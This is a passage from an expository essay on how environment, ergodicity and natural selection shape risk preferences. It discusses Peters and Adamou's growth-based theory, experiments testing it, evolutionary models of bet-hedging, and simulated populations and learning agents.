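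Peters and Adamou extend their result to other ways for wealth to fluctuate. They look for a function of wealth whose changes have the same distribution at every level of wealth. At each level, the function's slope must be inversely proportional to the size of the random swings in wealth. If swings are always the same size, the function is a straight line. If they are proportional to wealth, it is the logarithm, and if they are proportional to the square root of wealth, it is the square root. If swings become smaller as wealth rises, the function is convex, and a gambler who seeks risk does best because once she is rich, she is unlikely to become poor again.

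Average gains must also fit the function, and in many realistic cases they do not. Suppose someone earns a fixed wage and holds shares that fluctuate in proportion to her wealth. The fluctuations imply a logarithmic function, but the wage raises the logarithm of her wealth by more when she is poor than when she is rich. Her circumstances therefore fail Peters and Adamou's condition, even though the rules governing her wealth do not change over time.

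Comparing different kinds of options raises another difficulty. Suppose a person with $1,000 must choose permanently between a salary of $50,000 a year, which she can save but not invest, and a fund that grows by 1 per cent a year. Taken literally, the aim of being richer in the long run favours the fund, even though it would take nearly 1,100 years to overtake the saved salary.

Peters and Adamou also prove a result in the other direction. For any invertible utility function whose inverse is smooth enough, there is a pattern of fluctuating wealth for which maximising average utility is the best way to grow wealth. This raises the emptiness problem again, because we could explain almost any attitude to risk by supposing that the person believes her wealth fluctuates in the right way. The theory makes predictions only when a researcher knows, before observing the choices, how payoffs accumulate.

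Ergodicity economists also claim that people who maximise growth have an evolutionary advantage, because they will accumulate more than others in the long run. This is true of wealth, but for genes it holds only when the risk is shared. Collins also simulated a population in which each parent tosses its own coin and leaves 1.5 children on average after heads and 0.6 after tails, and found that selection favours parents who take the bet over those who refuse it.

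### Testing the switch

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people switch between the two rules. Eighteen people in Copenhagen gambled in a brain scanner on two days, starting each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They first watched nine abstract images repeatedly change their wealth. On the additive day, each image added or removed a fixed amount, up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. The instructions were the same on both days and did not mention the difference.

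The participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images. Each pair was a gamble, and they knew that either image in the chosen pair was equally likely to count. They did not see the results. At the end of each day, the experimenters picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied them to that participant's money.

Meder and colleagues estimated each person's relative risk aversion. If people maximise growth, it should be 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively. All 18 participants were more risk-averse on the multiplicative day, by an average of 1.001.

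A simpler measure gives weaker support for linear utility. Linear and logarithmic utility implied different choices in only 25 of each day's decisions. In these, participants took the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time on the multiplicative day and 49 per cent on the additive day, when people with linear utility should have mostly avoided it. The choices shifted in the predicted direction, but on this measure the additive choices favoured neither function.

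Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, ran another comparison and found that people were more cautious with multiplicative gambles only when they had to choose quickly. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people work out which rule makes their wealth grow, since more time to think should help them do so.

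*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with 58 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. This time participants saw their wealth throughout, and each result changed it immediately. They completed both sessions on the same day, with a break of at least ten minutes between them. Estimated relative risk aversion was 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative one, and it was higher in the latter for all 58 participants. Those who were more cautious than their peers in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

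Skjold and colleagues infer that evolution has favoured the mental agility to adapt quickly, not a specific set of utility functions. The speed of the change counts against a fixed utility function of in-game wealth after the next gamble. But it does not rule out a fixed function of the final payment, because people with such a function could also choose differently in the two sessions.

A simpler possible explanation is that participants learned only the order of the nine images, from worst to best, and always chose the pair with the higher average rank. In the first experiment, the additive images were evenly spaced in kroner and the multiplicative images were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A participant who followed this rule would therefore appear to have linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day, even if she had no idea how her wealth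 grew. The second experiment spaced its images in roughly the same way. Very uneven spacing would help to distinguish this rule from growth maximisation.

Participants also treated the experimental money as if it were all they had. Someone with 33,000 kroner in the bank and logarithmic utility over total wealth should be almost risk-neutral about doubling or halving another 1,000. Her choices would imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.03 over the experimental money, not 1. The experiments therefore show the same neglect of total wealth that makes people's refusals of small bets hard to explain.

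### Objections to ergodicity economics

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility needs ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions and can apply to a decision that one person makes once. The average utility can guide that decision even if nobody receives it, just as the average payoff of a lottery ticket can help someone judge whether the ticket is worth buying even if no ticket pays that amount.

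They also give an example in which maximising growth is a terrible plan. A person with $10,000 will play three rounds of either process A or process B. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving her with almost nothing. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 each round with a probability of 99.99 per cent and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000, so she has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. Yet A has the higher expected logarithmic growth, because her wealth falls by 3 powers of ten a round under A and by an average of about 19 under B.

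The example shows that a long-run average can mislead someone with few rounds left. B's disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds, so A's advantage is unlikely to matter unless the player plays a very long series. Peters and Adamou define their aim by what happens after enough time has passed, and they say randomness disappears only in that limit. They could therefore reply that three rounds are too few, but then a player can't use their theory to decide what to do in three rounds.

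Matthew Ford and John Kay made a similar objection, that ergodicity economics avoids the problem of uncertainty by dealing only with cases where no measurable uncertainty remains. The ergodicity economists' *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* accepts that the criticism would be sound if it described their theory correctly, but denies that it does. The reply is right that the theory applies to gambles with uncertain results. But without a rule for trading growth against risk over a short horizon, the theory cannot replace a utility function for most of the decisions people face.

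Doctor and colleagues also criticised an early version of Meder and colleagues' experiment. They argued that the analysis should apply utility to the final sum, not to each gamble separately, because participants received only that sum. The final sum had upper and lower limits, so gains were not purely additive or multiplicative. Multiplicative results were also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. This could make participants look more risk-averse even if their utility function stayed the same.

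Hidden results or poor learning are less likely to have caused the shift in Skjold and colleagues' experiment, because participants could see their wealth, every choice counted, and they identified the better of two images about equally well in both sessions. The experiment does not settle whether utility should apply to the final sum, and calculating with proportions may still be harder than calculating with fixed amounts. The experimenters also intervened when wealth became very high or low, and nobody could lose their own money.

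### When different agents choose alike

Samuelson pointed out that people with smooth utility functions will accept small enough bets at good odds. Agents with different utility functions therefore choose alike on such bets, which makes it hard for an observer to tell which function an agent has. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, show what this means for an agent that grows richer while its gambles stay the same size. In their example, an agent with linear utility values an even chance of gaining 10 or 100 the same as a certain gain of 55, whatever its wealth. The table shows the gamble's value to an agent with logarithmic utility.

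| Wealth before the gamble | Certain gain as good as the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 48.3 |
| 1,000 | 54.0 |
| 10,000 | 54.9 |

With no wealth, the two agents choose differently whenever the certain gain is between 31.6 and 55. With wealth of 10,000, they choose differently only when the certain gain is between 54.9 and 55. An observer who offered a rich agent ordinary gambles would probably conclude that it was risk-neutral, although the same agent would be cautious if it lost its money.

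When payoffs are proportional to wealth, linear and logarithmic utility lead to different choices however wealthy the gambler is. For example, a fair coin flip might raise wealth by 50 per cent or cut it by 40 per cent. A gambler with linear utility prefers this bet to any certain gain below 5 per cent, while one with logarithmic utility would accept a certain loss of up to about 5.1 per cent to avoid it.

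Price and Connaughton also simulated five agents with different degrees of risk aversion. In each round, the agents chose between a known change in wealth and a random one. The simulation was run 100,000 times for each of five types of gamble, which ranged from additive to almost fully multiplicative. For every type except the most multiplicative, the agents' choices would have converged as their wealth moved away from zero. Price and Connaughton therefore set the payoffs so that even the agent best suited to each type had no long-run growth, which kept wealth near the range where the agents chose differently.

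The agents' results were easier to tell apart after 300 rounds than after 30, and the agent whose utility function matched the gambles generally did best. But some bolder agents were lucky and finished with more, so it is hard to infer an agent's utility function from its final wealth. Its choices are more informative if the stakes are a large share of its wealth.

The same limit applies to natural selection as to the observer. If animals have large reserves and meet only small gambles of fixed size, selection can do little to shape the part of the utility function that would matter in a famine, unless famines are frequent enough.

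## What do the single-utility proofs assume about a stable environment?

Natural selection can prepare an animal for famine only if famines recur. Every proof that an agent will choose as if it had one utility function relies on a similar regularity, but the proofs differ in what has to stay the same. Robson compares how fast types grow in the long run. Sinn aims to prove the stronger claim that the losing type's share of the population falls to zero. In *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process*, Browne proves that a firm trying to avoid ruin invests like one with exponential utility. In *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins explain why the value of an animal's reserves settles into a fixed shape when many periods remain.

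| Result | What must stay constant | What must be independent over time | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type with the highest expected logarithm grows fastest | The odds in every generation | Each generation's luck, in the simplest version | The winner in one era may lose in the next |
| A rival's share falls to zero | A minimum gap in expected logarithms and a limit on variance, but not the odds themselves | Each generation's luck | The rival may keep its share or win |
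| Avoiding ruin matches exponential utility | The mean and variance of income and share returns, with no interest | Gains in different periods | No single exponential function fits |
| The value of reserves settles into a fixed shape | The chance of moving between any two levels of reserves, for each action | Each period's luck, given present reserves | The value also depends on the date or the weather |

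### What each proof needs

Robson's argument needs the same odds in every generation, because it uses the expected logarithm of one generation's growth to predict growth over many. Even his result for independent risk needs a fixed environment, because a change in the odds that affects everyone at once is itself a shared risk. This happens, for example, when wet years flood most of the river sites and dry years flood only a few.

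Sinn allows the odds to change from one generation to the next. But he defines the winning type as the one that picks the option with the highest expected logarithm in each generation, so its members must respond correctly when the odds change. Animals that always breed on high ground belong to that type only while high ground is the better choice.

The gap between the types must also last. In the original river example, the safe type's expected logarithm is 0.20 higher than the risky type's. Suppose this advantage shrank to half its original size in the second generation, a third in the third and so on, while luck mattered as much as before. After 1,000 generations the advantages would add up to about 1.5, but luck would typically have moved the logarithm of the ratio between the types by about 28, so either type could be ahead.

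Independence between generations matters just as much. Suppose a single coin toss before the first generation decides whether the river will flood every year or never. The safe type still has the higher expected logarithm in every generation, by the same 0.20. But with probability one half the river never floods, and the risky type triples in every generation and takes over.

Weaker dependence between years only slows selection down. If each year has a 90 per cent chance of being like the year before, the variance of the sum of logarithms is about nine times as large as with independent years. Sinn's method puts an upper bound on the chance that the risky type is still at least *e*^(−100) times as numerous as the safe type after 1,000 generations. The larger variance raises that bound from 8 to about 72 per cent, and it takes about 9,000 generations to fall back to 8 per cent.

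Browne's theorem requires the firm's prospects to stay the same, but a change in average income can alter them, just as interest can. The firm in the earlier example earned 1 million a year on average and did best to hold 2.8 million in shares, which matched an exponential utility function with a coefficient of 0.54. If its average income falls permanently to half a million, it should hold 4.7 million in shares, and the coefficient falls to 0.32. The firm takes more risk because it depends more on its shares for growth. If income switches between the two levels, the chance of ruin depends on the current level of income as well as on reserves, so the firm needs a separate utility function for each level.

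The bird that could carry at most 3 units of energy had relative survival values of 0, 0.33, 0.70 and 1 for its four levels of reserves, and with 1 unit it did best at the variable site. It lost energy on average at both sites. If milder weather swapped the probabilities of gaining and losing a unit at each site, the bird would gain energy on average at both. The values would then settle at 0, 0.62, 0.90 and 1, and the bird should use the steady site at every level.

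McNamara and colleagues report that for a small bird, these values usually settle within about two weeks. A spell of steady weather that lasts much longer can therefore have its own utility function over reserves. Regular changes, such as the seasons, are easier to handle because a biologist can add the time of year as an input, and the function then repeats every year.

### The utility of offspring and the utility of food

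In these examples, the aim stays the same while the utility of money or energy changes. Likewise, when selection favours the highest expected logarithm of a type's growth factor, that criterion can hold every year even though food is worth more in some years than in others.

Suppose a parent needs some food for itself, and each unit beyond that feeds one young. All members of a type must make the same choice between 5 units for certain and a shared gamble that gives 10 units or 3 with equal probability. In a mild year the parent needs 1 unit. The certain food then yields 4 young and the gamble yields 9 or 2, so the type should gamble, because 9 × 2 is greater than 4 × 4. In a harsh year the parent needs 2 units. The certain food then yields 3 young and the gamble yields 8 or 1, so the type should refuse the gamble, because 8 × 1 is less than 3 × 3.

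The utility of offspring is logarithmic in both years, but the utility of *x* units of food is ln(*x* − 1) in the mild year and ln(*x* − 2) in the harsh one. An observer who knew only the amounts of food and their odds could not fit both choices with a single function. One function does fit both if it takes the parent's need as a second input, as with the bird's requirement at dusk.

Robson and Robalino propose that animals inherit the utility function and learn the local odds. This works only while the effect of food on offspring hardly changes. If that effect does change, the inherited function will mislead the animal. Robson and Robalino add that selection can build in a solution only if the problem has persisted for a long time.

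### Good and bad years that persist

Changing odds can also make an agent look inconsistent when the utility of food stays the same. In the earlier example of fully shared river floods, an agent by the river has 3 offspring in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, while an agent on high ground always has 1.5. If good and bad years each persist with probability 0.9, a run of either lasts ten years on average, and half of all years are good in the long run.

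After a good year, the chance of another is 90 per cent. If a share *a* of the type breeds by the river, the expected logarithm of its growth factor is

0.9 × ln(1.5 + 1.5*a*) + 0.1 × ln(1.5 − *a*)

This expression rises until *a* = 1, so every member should go to the river. After a bad year the two probabilities swap, the expression falls as *a* rises from 0, and nobody should go. In general, if *q* is the probability of a good year, the best share of members to send is 2.5*q* − 1, or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is above 1. The table shows how the best policy depends on persistence.

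| Chance that a year is like the last | Share at the river after a good year | Share at the river after a bad year | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.53 |
| 60% | 50% | 0% | 1.56 |
| 70% | 75% | 0% | 1.64 |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 1.77 |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 1.94 |

A type that ignores the previous year can't grow by more than a factor of 1.53 per generation in any of these environments, because it faces good and bad years equally often. With 90 per cent persistence, if the two types start in equal numbers, the type that switches is typically about 19 billion times as numerous as the other after 100 generations. Its rule leads to the wrong choice whenever the weather changes. The flood that ends a run of good years halves its population, and in the first good year after a run of bad ones, all its members are still on high ground.

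An observer who ignored the previous year and assumed that the odds were always even would think that the animals' attitude to risk kept changing. If all members must make the same choice, the river is worth the same as a guaranteed 2.51 offspring after a good year and 0.60 after a bad one. The observer could explain the first value with a utility function of *x*^3.9, which is extremely risk-seeking, and the second with −1/*x*^3.9, which is extremely risk-averse. An observer who took the previous year into account would need only logarithmic utility and the correct probabilities to explain both values.

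*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes a similar confusion about patience. Suppose a fruit grows by the same amount every day, and an animal faces a constant daily risk of losing it. The animal should pick the fruit on day 20 if the risk is 5 per cent, and on day 10 if it is 10 per cent. Anyone who didn't know about the risk would conclude that an animal that picked on day 10 was less patient than one that waited until day 20.

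### Odds that depend on the past

Sinn's proof does not cover the type that switches, because it assumes that luck in one generation is independent of luck in the next. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, prove a result without this assumption. They consider an investor who divides her money among several assets in each period and reinvests everything. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she maximises the expected logarithm of each period's return, given everything she knows so far. This holds however the odds change or depend on the past. The result also covers the type that switches, because a type that divides its members between two sites is in the same position as an investor who divides her money between two assets.

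The proof shows that, whatever a rival does, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the investor's does not rise on average in any period. In the river example, if a rival type stays on high ground after a good year, its relative numbers halve with probability 0.9 and triple with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.75 times the previous ratio. If a rival type goes to the river after a bad year, its relative numbers fall to a third with probability 0.9 and double with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5 times. Mixtures give averages between these figures and 1.

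Because the average ratio never rises, a rival that starts with equal numbers has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever becoming 100 times as numerous as the switching type. It also cannot keep growing exponentially faster. But a rival that makes one mistake and then copies the switching type can keep its share of the population forever. As in Sinn's proof, a rival vanishes only if its disadvantage adds up over time.

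Algoet and Cover also show that the investor's growth rate settles at a constant, but this result requires stability. They assume that the process is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical pattern is the same at all times, even if one year depends on the last. They also assume that it is *ergodic*, which here means that every history shows the same long-run frequencies. For the switching type, the constant corresponds to the factor of 1.94. Access to more of the past never lowers the rate, and in this example the previous year holds all the useful information.

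When a single coin toss decides the river's whole future, the process is stationary but not ergodic. The investor's growth rate still converges, but to a value that depends on the toss. In the long run she does as well as if she had known the result from the start. The theorem also covers markets that become stable only after a while, as long as the investor does not go broke first.

These results assume that the investor knows the correct odds conditional on the past. Algoet (1992), in *Universal Schemes for Prediction, Gambling and Portfolio Selection*, shows that in a stationary ergodic market she can learn these odds and still reach the same long-run growth rate. But she must remember what she has learned, and an animal that lives for one season has no memory of the season before. It would need some other sign of last year's weather, such as fresh silt on the river bank.

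### Why working backwards is not enough

We found the utility functions of the animal at dusk by working backwards from its deadline, which is called *dynamic programming*. This method starts by giving each possible final state a fixed value. We can do this when selection favours the highest average result across individuals, because one animal's contribution to the average does not depend on the others' final states.

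When the environment fluctuates for everyone at once, there may be no such fixed values. McNamara, Webb and Collins (1995) point out that individual optimisation then fails. Suppose the years are independent again, with even odds of a flood, and offspring are measured relative to the population average, as Curry proposed. If everyone else is in one place, whether by the river or on high ground, an animal does better in the other.

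A calculation that started with all the animals on high ground would therefore assign them all to the river, then all back to high ground, and so on forever. At the best mixture both sites are worth the same, so working backwards gives a tie and does not determine what share of the animals should go to each site.

In *Finite-horizon dynamic optimisation when the terminal reward is a concave functional*, Collins and McNamara (1998) solve a general version of this problem, in which the reward depends on the whole distribution of final states. Their method improves a policy step by step until it reaches the best one, which usually requires individuals to choose at random. In a very large population, individuals who follow this policy independently do as well as they could under any coordinated plan.

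Dan Cohen's model of seeds, which McNamara and colleagues discuss, is a simple case of such bet-hedging. A seed can germinate this year or stay dormant until the next. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A germinating seed leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. The type grows fastest, by about 15 per cent a year, when each seed germinates with probability one third.

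Dynamic programming still works for some problems of this kind. McNamara (2000), in *A classification of dynamic optimization problems in fluctuating environments*, sorts models by which chance events affect individuals separately and which affect the whole population, and identifies which models the method can solve alone. For the others, biologists can't calculate the value of an animal's energy or size until they know how the rest of the population is distributed.

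### Choices that look inconsistent

An animal can also use its present options to predict what comes next. In *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues model a forager that dies if its reserves reach zero and breeds whenever they reach an upper threshold. In each period its reserves change by −8, −2, +2 or +8 units, depending on which of four states the environment is in. The environment has a 5 per cent chance per period of switching to each of the other three states, so each state lasts about seven periods on average.

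The forager then gets one chance to swap this certain change for a gamble with the same average. The table shows which choice leads to more young over the forager's lifetime when it has 50 units in reserve.

| Certain change | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 8 | 27% chance of gaining 30 | Certain gain |
| Gain 2 | 7% chance of gaining 30 | Gamble |
| Lose 2 | 7% chance of losing 30 | Certain loss |
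| Lose 8 | 27% chance of losing 30 | Gamble |

This matches what psychologists call the *fourfold pattern*, in which people seek risk when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoid it when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. The forager in this model shows the pattern even though it weighs probabilities correctly, whereas economists have often explained the pattern by supposing that people give too much weight to small probabilities.

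In very good conditions, an animal will probably reach the breeding threshold before conditions change, so it doesn't need to gamble. In moderately good conditions, its reserves grow slowly and the next change is more likely to be for the worse, so it should gamble to reach the threshold in time. In moderately bad conditions, it can survive small losses while it waits for conditions to improve. In very bad conditions, it may starve before they improve, so it should gamble.

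The pattern holds only when each state lasts between about 3 and 1,700 periods on average. If conditions change faster, current conditions are too weak a predictor of future ones, and if they change more slowly, a single gamble hardly affects how many young the forager leaves. The pattern also depends on which other states are possible. A forager losing 8 units per period should gamble if that is the worst possible state, but accept the loss if another possible state would have it losing 9. It should usually avoid risk in every state if its reserves grow on average across all states, and seek risk in every state if they shrink.

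A forager with 50 units of reserves should gamble if it has just lost 8 units and refuse if it has just gained 8. A single value function can explain both choices if it depends on reserves and present conditions, but not if it depends on reserves alone. Mallpress and colleagues calculate this two-input function from the forager's expected number of young.

The model does not easily explain why people show all four preferences in a single sitting, when their circumstances have not changed. Within each state, the curve has much the same shape over most levels of reserves, so a forager in very good conditions should refuse long shots as well as likely gains. The model can explain the human pattern only if people treat each hypothetical offer as a sign of how conditions have changed, which Mallpress and colleagues suggest may happen automatically. They also acknowledge that the preferences in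 their model are weak, and that it does not explain experiments in which people learned the odds from experience and showed the opposite pattern for gains and losses.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that when options change over time, an animal that maximises its rate of food intake may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen because an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return.

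A short deadline can have the same effect. Suppose an animal must leave in four minutes. A nut provides 8 units of food and takes three minutes to eat, a root provides 7 and takes four, and a berry provides 3 and takes one. A rival will take the berry if the animal doesn't eat it first. The animal should choose the nut over the root and the root over the berry. But if it is offered the berry and the nut, it should eat the berry first, because it then has time for both and gets 11 units.

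No utility function over the three foods fits these choices. The animal also chooses the root over the berry when only those two are available, but takes the berry first when the nut is available too. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the similar example of a developer who renovates one house at a time and may prefer house B to house A, but buy A when a third house is also for sale. Both sets of choices are consistent if we describe the options as plans, such as eating the berry and then the nut. The animal's utility is always the total food it gets.

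### Change that outpaces selection

Animals can respond to changes like these only if their ancestors met them often enough for selection to shape the response. McNamara and colleagues list a stationary environment as the first assumption behind any explanation of behaviour by natural selection. When conditions fluctuate, the probability of each kind of year has to stay the same. They give the example of birds that prefer to incubate the largest egg. This preference probably serves them well in the wild, but under artificial conditions it can lead them to sit on objects too large to be eggs.

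A slow change in the odds can leave a population poorly adapted for a long time. Suppose floods strike independently in half of all years, and every animal inherits the best chance of going to the river for those odds, which is one in four. If floods then start to strike in 40 per cent of years, the best chance becomes one half, but a type with that chance grows only about 2 per cent faster per generation than the old type. Starting from one animal in a million, it typically needs about 690 generations to become as numerous as the old type. If floods had become only 5 percentage points less frequent, the new best type would need about 2,800 generations, because halving the change reduces the advantage to about a quarter.

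At 25 years per generation, 690 generations take about 17,000 years. Sinn notes that human cultural history covers only about 10,000 years, and that some preferences that once helped our ancestors reproduce, such as those for violence and overeating, no longer do. If risk preferences changed as slowly as the inherited mixture in this example, people's attitudes to risk would still reflect the gambles hunter-gatherers faced.

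A new environment can also reveal differences that selection never acted on. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved but differ in a new one, and some may do very badly there. The same is true of utility functions. The square root and the logarithm, for example, led to the same choice of breeding site until the river became slightly more productive.

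If the odds keep changing back and forth, the best inherited habit may suit none of the conditions in which the animals live. Suppose eras of 300 generations alternate between floods in 40 per cent of years and floods in 60 per cent. The best share of members to send to the river is one half in the drier eras and zero in the wetter ones. Among types that never adjust, the one that grows fastest in the long run sends a quarter. A type that could tell which era it was in would grow about 2 per cent faster per generation, so selection would favour it only if the ability to tell reduced its growth by less than that.

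## What risk preferences do simulated populations and learning agents acquire?

Animals can adapt to a changing environment through inherited habits, learning, or both. Researchers have simulated both processes on computers, where they can track every choice and its consequences. The simulated agents often develop risk preferences that nobody programmed into them. These preferences can come from the size of the population, errors in choosing, or the way a learner decides which options to try again.

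### Rare gambles in small groups

In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated the evolution of agents that each gamble once in their lives. Each agent inherits a probability of winning, and its prize is 1 divided by that probability, so the average payoff is the same for every agent. An agent with a probability of 1 always receives 1 unit, while an agent with a probability of ½ receives 2 units half the time and otherwise nothing. The population size stays constant, and an agent's chance of being a parent is proportional to its winnings. One offspring in a hundred gets a random probability instead of its parent's.

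If risk did not affect selection, the average number would stay close to 0.5. After 950 generations, populations of 100 averaged 0.69 across 1,000 runs, so the agents had become somewhat risk-averse. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no risk preference.

This is consistent with Robson's result that selection favours the most expected offspring under independent risk, because in a small population of fixed size a fair gamble lowers an agent's expected offspring. The agent's own prize noticeably raises the total against which its winnings count. Suppose 99 agents take a safe 1 unit each and one takes an even chance of 2 units or nothing. If it wins, the total is 101 units, so it can expect 100 × 2/101 = 1.98 offspring instead of 2. On average it leaves 0.99 offspring, while the safe agents leave slightly more than 1. An agent that takes a 1% chance of 100 units does much worse,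 because it can expect only 50 offspring instead of 100 when it wins, and so leaves 0.50 on average. In a population of 10,000, gambling on 2 units lowers an agent's expected offspring by only 0.01%.

As long as the others play safe, an agent with winnings *x* can expect 100*x*/(*x* + 99) offspring. This curve is concave and serves as a utility function over winnings. It is a case of Curry's proposal to measure offspring relative to the population average. As with Curry's proposal generally, the function doesn't carry over from one population to another, because it straightens as the population grows and shifts when the other agents' winnings change.

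Hintze and colleagues also gave every agent a guaranteed payoff on top of the gamble, and the larger it was, the weaker the preference for safety. In a population of 100, gambling on 2 units reduces an agent's offspring by about 1 per cent with no guaranteed payoff, but by less than a hundredth of a per cent with 10 guaranteed units. Selection has little effect on differences smaller than one divided by the population size, because chance outweighs them. Repeating the gamble within a lifetime also weakened the preference, since good and bad results average out. Even so, small populations still evolved some risk aversion with as many as ten repetitions. The model therefore predicts caution about rare, decisive events, such as contests for mates, but not about everyday meals.

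Many human ancestors may have lived in groups of about 150 within a much larger population. In simulations with 128 groups of 128 agents, risk aversion evolved even when half the members of each group migrated every generation. This result depends on the assumption that agents compete only within their group and that every group produces the same number of offspring however well its members do, which may not hold for people. If a group could grow after a member's big win, the winner would have more offspring, and selection for risk aversion would be weaker.

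When risk is shared, the favoured choice also depends on how much is at stake. In Fan, Tao and Li's *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference* (2022), a fraction *w* of a parent's offspring depends on its choice and the rest are guaranteed. Suppose a parent chooses between the high ground, which gives 1.5, and the river, where every site gives 3 or every site gives 0.5. If the guaranteed part gives one offspring per unit of the remaining fraction, the parent leaves 1 + 0.5*w* offspring on high ground, and 1 + 2*w* or 1 − 0.5*w* at the river. The logarithmic rule favours the high ground when *w* is above 0.4 and the river when it is below. So a type whose utility is always the logarithm of its total offspring can accept a gamble when the stakes are small and refuse the same gamble when they are large.

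Fan and colleagues use the same idea to explain Allais's paradox, with *w* standing for how much attention a person gives to a choice. Someone with $14,000 would make both of the popular choices if *w* were above 0.843 for the first pair of lotteries and below it for the second. But with any fixed *w*, the rule is ordinary expected utility and can't produce both choices. The explanation therefore works only if people give more attention to the first pair than to the second, and testing it requires a separate measure of attention.

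### Noisy choices and many competitors

A more recent simulation seems to point the other way. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) conclude that risk-seeking types win when many types compete. Their agents choose between two lotteries, each with a prize of 10 to 100 units and a 5 to 95 per cent chance of winning. An agent raises the prize to a power ρ and multiplies it by its own estimate of the probability, which may be biased. It tends to choose the lottery with the higher result, and a parameter β controls how often it makes mistakes. With β at 0.4, an agent that values lotteries at their average payoff picks the better one 88 per cent of the time when the averages differ by 5 units.

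The first simulations had 15 types, combining three attitudes to risk with five ways of treating probabilities. A population of 45,000, split equally among the types, evolved for 100 generations in each of 10,000 environments. The type with ρ = 1.5 and unbiased probabilities came to dominate when choices were very noisy (β at 0.2 or less), while the risk-neutral type came to dominate when choices were more accurate. Wu and Pulcu then let 1,000 types with random parameters compete in each environment, and most of the winners had ρ above 1. When these winners competed against each other, the type that won had a ρ of 1.88.

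Agents in this model cannot starve, and one agent's winnings do not reduce what is left for the others. Reproduction depends on the average payoff of each type's choices, so luck in the lotteries has no effect on it. An agent that always chose the option with the higher average payoff would therefore do at least as well as any other. Real risk-seeking can help only if it reduces mistakes.

Squaring the average payoffs before comparing them reduces mistakes, because an agent errs less often when the values it assigns to two lotteries are further apart. If the averages are 30 and 28 and the choice sensitivity β is 0.4, an agent that compares them directly picks the better lottery 69 per cent of the time. An agent that squares them first compares 900 with 784 and practically never makes a mistake, although it ranks the lotteries the same way. Raising the individual prizes to a power greater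 than 1, instead of the averages, also spreads the values out, but it makes the agent overvalue lotteries with a small chance of a large prize. When choices are very noisy, the gain in accuracy outweighs this bias.

The champion avoids nearly all of the cost because, as well as raising prizes to the power 1.88, it underweights probabilities by a formula close to raising them to the power 1.86. Raising both to nearly the same power is almost the same as raising the average payoff to that power. The table uses the champion's parameters to calculate the sure amount it values as much as a chance of winning 100 units.

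| Chance of winning 100 | Average payoff | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 25% | 25 | 25.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 50.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 90.4 |

An agent with these preferences is very nearly risk-neutral by the usual definition. Wu and Pulcu call it risk-seeking because they judge risk attitude by ρ alone.

This probably also explains why the number of competitors seemed to matter. None of the original 15 types combined a steep curve for prizes with a matching curve for probabilities, but among 1,000 random types a few are likely to come close. The direct evidence for an effect of competition is weak. Across eight sets of simulations, ρ rose with the number of competitors, but the correlation was only 0.35 and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). Wu and Pulcu suggest that their results may shed light on traders and on gambling addiction, but a model without scarcity,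 ruin or luck gives little support for that. The model is more useful for showing that an agent's utility curve can be a poor guide to its attitude to risk when the agent also distorts probabilities.

### How a learner comes to look risk-averse

The agents discussed so far knew the odds. A learner has to estimate them from its own experience, and its choices determine what experience it gets.

Suppose a bee can visit a constant flower that always gives 5 units of nectar or a variable flower that gives 9 or 1 with equal probability. It knows that the constant flower gives 5. After each visit to the variable flower, it moves its estimate of that flower's yield halfway towards the amount it just found. It chooses the variable flower with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(5 − estimate)), so it usually visits the flower with the higher estimate. The bee values every unit of nectar equally.

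Suppose the bee's estimate of the variable flower starts at 5. If its first visit brings 9 units, the estimate rises to 7. The bee then chooses that flower 88 per cent of the time, so it usually returns at once and finds out whether the first visit was lucky. If the first visit brings 1 unit, the estimate falls to 3. The bee then chooses the flower only 12 per cent of the time and takes more than eight rounds, on average, to try it again. If that visit brings 9 units, the estimate rises to 6 and the bee soon returns. If it then finds 1 unit, the estimate drops to 3.5 and the bee again stays away for a long time.

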